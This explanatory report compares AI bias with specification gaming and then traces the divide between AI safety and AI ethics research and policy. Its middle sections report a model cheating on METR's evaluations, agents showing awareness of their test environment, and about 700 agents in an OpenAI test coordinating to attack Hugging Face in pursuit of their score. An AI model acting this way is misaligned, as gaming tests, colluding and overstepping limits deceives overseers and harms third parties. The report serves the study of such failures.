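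An assistant's habit of agreeing with users can also become bias without any reference to a person's group. Suppose 40 percent of the users in one community and 10 percent in another mention the same false belief about a medicine, and the assistant agrees with half of them. Then 20 percent of the first community and 5 percent of the second get dangerous advice. The assistant treats all users the same way, and every user may rate the answer highly. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, this is still bias if the first community has an equal claim to accurate advice, as most people would say it does. In this case, better ratings would help with both the specification error and the bias if the raters knew the facts about the medicine.

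### Prejudice that ratings do not reach

Ratings also depend on what raters notice. Blodgett and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which researchers told some raters, before they judged tweets, that the wording might reflect a dialect. These raters were significantly less likely than the others to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive. A model trained on the other group's labels would learn to treat the dialect itself as offensive.

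In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published a study in Nature that tested what language models associate with African American English. They gave models the same statements in that dialect and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary murder trials where a statement was the only evidence, the models chose the death penalty for about 28 percent of these speakers and 23 percent of the others.

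When the researchers asked about black people directly, newer models mostly answered with favourable adjectives. GPT-3.5, whose training included human ratings, gave more favourable answers to these direct questions than GPT-3, but its responses to the dialect were no less prejudiced. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that such training can cover up racism while leaving it in place underneath. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ratings. The trials were also imaginary, so they do not measure how often a real system has hurt someone.

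Raters will mark down an openly racist answer, but they probably miss subtler prejudice because it appears only when two versions of the same question are compared, and each rater normally sees one. A rater who sees a model recommend a speaker for work as a cleaner can't tell that it would have recommended the same person, in standard English, for work as a professor. Joe Collier used this kind of comparison to find the penalty at St George's, by entering the same applicant twice.

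In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found the same split more widely. They tested eight models that developers had trained to behave acceptably, using word associations modelled on the psychologists' test that Caliskan and her colleagues had adapted. The models seldom endorsed a stereotype when asked directly, but their associations followed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In a study of German dialects the same year, models were also prejudiced against dialect speakers, but more so when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when it included text written in the dialect. Perhaps developers and raters had worked hard to reduce American racism but had given little attention to prejudice against speakers of German dialects.

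Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of preexisting bias explains where this prejudice comes from, and the idea of a value missing from the objective explains why training on the ratings doesn't remove it. Specification gaming adds little to this explanation. A model could end up like this without exploiting the ratings, because training changed the answers that raters saw and nothing in the objective required it to change the others.

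### When cheating spoils the measurement

Developers now also train language models on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that has to pass tests. This avoids the raters' weaknesses but brings back the older kind of reward hacking.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there are over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

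The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

How cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person eight hours, and passes eight, five of them by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, it passed 30 percent, so its horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, it passed 80 percent. If the five cheating runs are left out, it passed three of five, or 60 percent, but this is based on half as many runs. Leaving out such runs cost METR all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and it considered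 none of its three estimates robust.

Construct validity explains the problem of scoring cheating runs better than Goodhart's law does. METR wants to measure ability. Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Nobody knows which is true, because the model did not try. METR also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate does not depend only on the model.

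Other evidence on frequency has improved since Krakovna and colleagues collected their examples. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so this collection has the same weakness as the earlier list. Gray Swan instead runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which each model cheats. The lowest rate is 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the highest as 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent.

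This comes closer to a test of the prediction that better systems will game more, because the tasks stay the same. The results fit the prediction poorly, since Flash, Google's lighter and cheaper line, cheats far more than Astra, OpenAI's flagship. But the models also differ in training, and some developers have probably worked harder to discourage cheating. The results are compatible with the view that ability makes cheating easier but training can more than offset this effect.

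A low rate of misbehaviour could also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that it might therefore become more worried if later models misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown considerable awareness of its test environment. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but a capable model might still recognise a test. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had the right to approve its post, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

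### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It set up tens of thousands of agents, which were copies of the models that could operate a computer by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into test software through a particular weakness, and retrieve a secret code as proof. The test's makers had not realised that some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in.

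According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

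Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so an agent could have submitted the code and passed.

METR's evidence that agents "believed" or "wanted" something is mostly the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read them. They could not run the main model involved. Their account of the motive is an interpretation, though it fits the agents' messages and actions.

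Specification gaming describes part of this behaviour, because a pass on an impossible task would satisfy the scorer without giving OpenAI any information about hacking skill. But the Lego arm that flipped its block broke no instruction, whereas these agents joined the attack even though they wrote that it was unethical and outside their task. A language model's specification includes written instructions as well as a score, and the two can conflict. These agents pursued the score, as they understood it, against the instructions. The 2020 definition, behaviour that satisfies the literal specification, fits them only if the specification is the scorer alone. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol when it used strategies that a task forbade.

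The difference affects the remedy. The Lego arm needed a better description of the task, but more careful wording would not obviously have stopped agents that had already recognised a limit and crossed it. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, which agents could pass only by cheating, but it would also have needed to train the agents to put the limits above the score, and to build barriers that held when training failed.

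Some older ideas fit better. Campbell's idea fits the efforts to tamper with records, since a score decided who passed. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the score left out something of value, Hugging Face's security, which agents could sacrifice for information about the score. The concept of unfair bias doesn't help here, because Hugging Face was targeted for what its computers might contain, not for belonging to any group.

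None of these ideas easily explains why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. A system that simply pursued its own reward would have no reason to do this. The agents may have done it partly because they had little to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets, or told them that their scores were already worthless. But METR also found a general inclination to help "peers", which the test's scoring did not reward. The investigation did not cover how training had produced that inclination.

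## How the framings divided research and policy

Most researchers have treated bias and specification error as separate subjects, despite arguments for joining them. AI safety researchers mainly study accidents and loss of control, while AI ethics researchers mainly study fairness, accountability and the harm that systems already do. The two communities overlap, but they developed with different meeting places, donors and vocabularies, and some of their best-known members quarrelled in public in 2023. Governments later used the words "bias" and "safety" in ways that neither community had chosen.

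### Separate homes

The safety community's institutions are older than the ethics community's. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to keep powerful technologies from causing large-scale harm, followed in 2014. Ethics researchers held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014. It led to a full conference, now called FAccT, in 2018. Another conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), began the same year.

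Safety researchers had no peer-reviewed conference of their own. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they had to supplement published safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because so much safety research first appears as preprints or blog posts. Safety researchers also argue on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Someone who read everything presented at FAccT could easily miss this research and the debates about it.

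The communities also had different donors. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, funded much other safety research. The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped start DAIR, an AI ethics institute, in 2021. Technology companies employed both safety and ethics researchers.

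In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of the AI safety community's culture in the journal First Monday. They looked at the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce each other and tie members' moral convictions to their factual claims. A student might read about human extinction on a forum, get career advice from people who expect it, and win a prize for an essay on it, all without meeting a sceptic. That would help explain why members agree, although a belief that spreads this way can still be true. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that equivalent research on AI ethics is largely missing, so nobody can say whether that community is any less uniform.

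The two communities use different vocabularies even where their subjects are similar. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appear almost only in ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost only in safety papers. Both communities want to know why a model gives the output it does. An ethics researcher might want the imaginary bank to give a rejected applicant an explanation she can act on, while a safety researcher might examine the model's internal workings to monitor and control it.

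Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, did not always divide the two framings as clearly as it does now. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) said that no known technical research agenda discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. It expected fruitful collaboration, because many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts in ethics, but it admitted to neglecting many other safety and social issues.

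### The parrots and the pause

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), submitted to FAccT in October 2020, criticised the race to build larger language models. It compared these models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the models' training text overrepresents dominant viewpoints and contains biases that could harm marginalised people. They also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect text faster than anyone can record what is in it.

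A language model's training text acts as a specification, although nobody wrote it as one. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to take responsibility for it. They recommended that developers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, curate and document the data, and check before development whether a project supports the values of the people it affects.

The dispute that followed was between researchers and their employer and had little to do with AI safety. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethics team. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that Google fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google described her departure as a resignation. She later founded DAIR.

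The two communities clashed directly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

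It also cited the parrots paper as evidence that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The paper supports only part of that claim. Bender and colleagues did think large language models were risky, but partly because people too readily mistake fluent text for intelligence.

The four researchers replied on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed that synthetic media should carry watermarks and that unelected technology leaders should not make the big decisions. But they accused the institute of ignoring three existing harms: worker exploitation and data theft, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power among a few people. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology.

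The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It listed "discrimination and bias" first among the present harms that it found deeply concerning, and said that these harms and the risks from future systems were "not mutually exclusive challenges". The letter itself had touched on present harm by asking for liability for harm caused by AI, but it had not mentioned discrimination. That October the institute and Encode Justice proposed three American policies meant to address both current and future harms.

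### Harm now and harm later

The case for concentrating on present harm starts from limited resources. If a regulator has ten inspectors and assigns four to study loss of control, six are left to examine loan models. Those six can find people who have been wronged and often a remedy, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital algorithm. The other four may be preparing for something that never happens. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the parrots paper with Bender and Gebru, told reporters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

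The DAIR statement also argued that talking about a language model as a powerful mind makes its maker's product seem more impressive and its maker seem less to blame for what the model does. It insisted that the builders are accountable. It also called for giving a say to the people AI systems affect most, such as immigrants under automated surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

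In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This counts against a simple version of the claim that such warnings distract people, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. The experiments did not test how governments and foundations divide their money, which matters more to the regulator's ten inspectors.

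The case for preparing early rests on Wiener's condition. Waiting for documented victims is reasonable if people can stop a system and repair the damage, but not if the system acts too fast to stop or the damage is permanent. In its letter, the institute therefore argued that developers need stronger evidence of safety as the possible effects of a system grow. It conceded in its answers to critics that it might be wrong about how soon very capable systems would arrive, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. The argument doesn't depend on longtermism, since a catastrophe within twenty years would kill people who are alive today. It also applies to machines without minds, as long as they can do a great deal of damage.

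The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 makes it harder to call such risks imaginary. It also supports DAIR's point about accountability, because OpenAI had set impossible tasks for its agents and failed to contain them.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often the two kinds of work compete. A law that makes developers keep records and report incidents would help with both biased loan models and escaped agents, and both sides in 2023 wanted more oversight of developers. Other work, such as building a better sandbox for agents, would not help a borrower rejected by a biased model. How people divide a budget between the two depends on how likely and how bad they think the later harms are.

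### Attempts at reconciliation

Some researchers had tried to end the division before the pause letter. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to split the debate into near-term and long-term camps, because the connections between the two camps' concerns deserved more attention. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone explained that the labels were confusing because "long-term" could mean that a problem involves more advanced systems than today's, that its effects will last or arrive far in the future, that it is more speculative, or that it is extreme in scale. A problem can be long-term in one of these senses but not another. For example, a feed that ranks posts by engagement uses existing technology, but it might damage a country's politics over decades, and nobody is certain how badly.

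In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to reconcile the communities by broadening the idea of safety. They argued that tying safety to existential risk excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes those who doubt the risk resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual cases. They therefore saw AI safety as an extension of the engineering that keeps aircraft and medicines safe.

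The review's search method partly determined this result. It searched for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in statistics. It also left out web forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review shows that a lot of ordinary engineering can reasonably count as AI safety, but it is weaker evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly work on.

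### How wide is the gap?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division through co-authorship and reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labelled authors in a similar way, based on all their papers.

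That figure leaves out more than half of the authors in the network. Of the 4,564 with at least two papers, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent pure ethics and 51 percent mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of the safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of the ethics authors' links were with their own camp. For every link between the camps, there are therefore about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 links out of 5.9, or 83 percent, stay within a camp. The numbers fit if one ignores every link to a mixed author. The same calculation reproduces their separate result for papers, so they almost certainly counted this way.

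The remaining authors do divide into safety and ethics camps. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, only about 51 percent of their links would have been within the same camp, assuming that authors in both camps had the same number of links on average.

The labels are rough, though. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validating a model counts as mixed. The language model agreed with human checkers on more than 90 percent of a sample, but it was used only to select relevant papers, and keywords determined the camp. Authors with more papers also have more chances to use a word from the other list, so some mixed authors may never have worked in both camps.

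Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the connections between the camps are fragile. They write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the bridging connections, but the corresponding result in the paper is about authors. The 5 percent of authors with the most connections lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one camp to the other. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same share of authors still lay on 86.4 percent. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would exist without any division between safety and ethics.

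Another of their results complicates the picture of two closed camps:

| Pair of authors | Share connected by a chain of at most five links |
| --- | --- |
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| One in each | 16.9% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |

If authors had been assigned to the two camps at random, about 21.5 percent of the pairs with one author in each camp would have been connected. The actual share was lower, so there is some separation. But an ethics author was slightly more likely to have a short connection to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to work in many small groups that are often far from each other and from safety researchers.

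Co-authorship is also a poor measure of what people read. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study examined the papers themselves, using a language model to score 3,536 of them on how far they engaged with the other community and combined its ideas with their own. Of these, 95.4 percent fell into a category called disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other side. Attacks were rare, but more than four times as common in ethics papers (about 1.5 percent) as in safety papers (about 0.3 percent).

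The 95.4 percent figure is weaker evidence of deliberate disengagement than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could get the label simply by not discussing the other community. A statistician who writes about calibrated risk scores has no particular reason to mention loss of control. The measure therefore has a construct validity problem, because it does not distinguish silence from refusal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also counted everything published at AIES as ethics, although the pause letter cites a 2022 AIES paper about AI as a possible existential risk factor.

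Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, of the 59 papers that connected the two communities, about 31 percent dealt with moral reasoning and 25 percent with learning rewards, compared with about 10 percent of the disengaged papers for each. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust to attack. Yet technical safeguards can create bias. They quote earlier research which found that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models' predictions against marginalised groups. A researcher who checked only for toxicity would count such a model as an improvement.

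### Whether to study people

A survey suggests that some of the division is about methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. They grouped the researchers as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area.

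The groups largely agreed on how serious four imagined risks were. They rated biased decisions and human extinction above the other two, and biased decisions as more imminent than extinction. They differed more over evidence. Technical researchers had a weaker preference than sociotechnical researchers for studying people over methods such as automated benchmarks. But Bo and colleagues estimated that even technical researchers favoured human studies for serious current risks. Technical researchers also collaborated less across disciplines than the sociotechnical and governance groups.

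All the groups valued research with people more than they practised it, and they named lack of time and money as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee had lost the funding for an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another said computational work cost less than $1,000 a paper. This difference in cost could push researchers in either community towards benchmarks, whether or not they consider benchmarks valid.

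Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the communities together, so the survey probably overstates how much those communities agree. Even so, one governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another participant thought the attempts to bridge the divide had been superficial.

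### Bias and safety in government

Roytburg and Miller argue that the division has spread to policy, and cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 as a document that largely neglects bias. The report is a poor example because it has sections on bias and loss of control in the same chapter. Decisions by the British and American governments are better evidence that officials treat the subjects differently.

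When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The official announcement, reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, went further and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

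In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a "fairness innovation challenge". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was not reassured and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped from the renamed institute's work (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

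Kyle had a point about who should decide what counts as bias. Choosing a fairness criterion depends on values, as Robert Linn wrote of educational tests in 1976, and elected politicians have a better claim to make that choice than government scientists do. But scientists can measure bias without choosing a criterion. The institute could report a model's error rates for different groups and leave ministers to judge whether the difference is unfair. The institute still has to decide which risks are the "most serious", and that decision also involves values.

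The change did not clearly favour AI safety either. In his *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, arguing that the most advanced models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still had its new name and was part of the Cabinet Office.

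The American government kept using the word "bias" but gave it another meaning. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order uses "bias" mainly to mean ideological slant and presents diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading source of it, whereas many researchers in AI ethics consider them part of the remedy for bias.

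The older definitions still help with the order's own examples. In one, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. This counts as bias under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition if the model did it systematically, because it treats a group worse without a good reason. In another, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini had done something similar in 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, which was a specification error made in an attempt to correct a bias.

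The two meanings of bias can require opposite things of a developer. Suppose a model completes "the nurse said that" with "she" 60 percent of the time, as its training text does, and the developer adjusts it to 50 percent. A researcher in AI ethics might call this removing a stereotype, while an official applying the order might call it inserting an ideological judgment. The principle of truth-seeking does not resolve this disagreement, because the 60 percent describes what people wrote, not how many nurses are women. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting the order's two principles into government contracts. The order covers only what federal agencies buy, but a company that does not want to maintain a separate government model may apply the principles to the model it offers all its customers.
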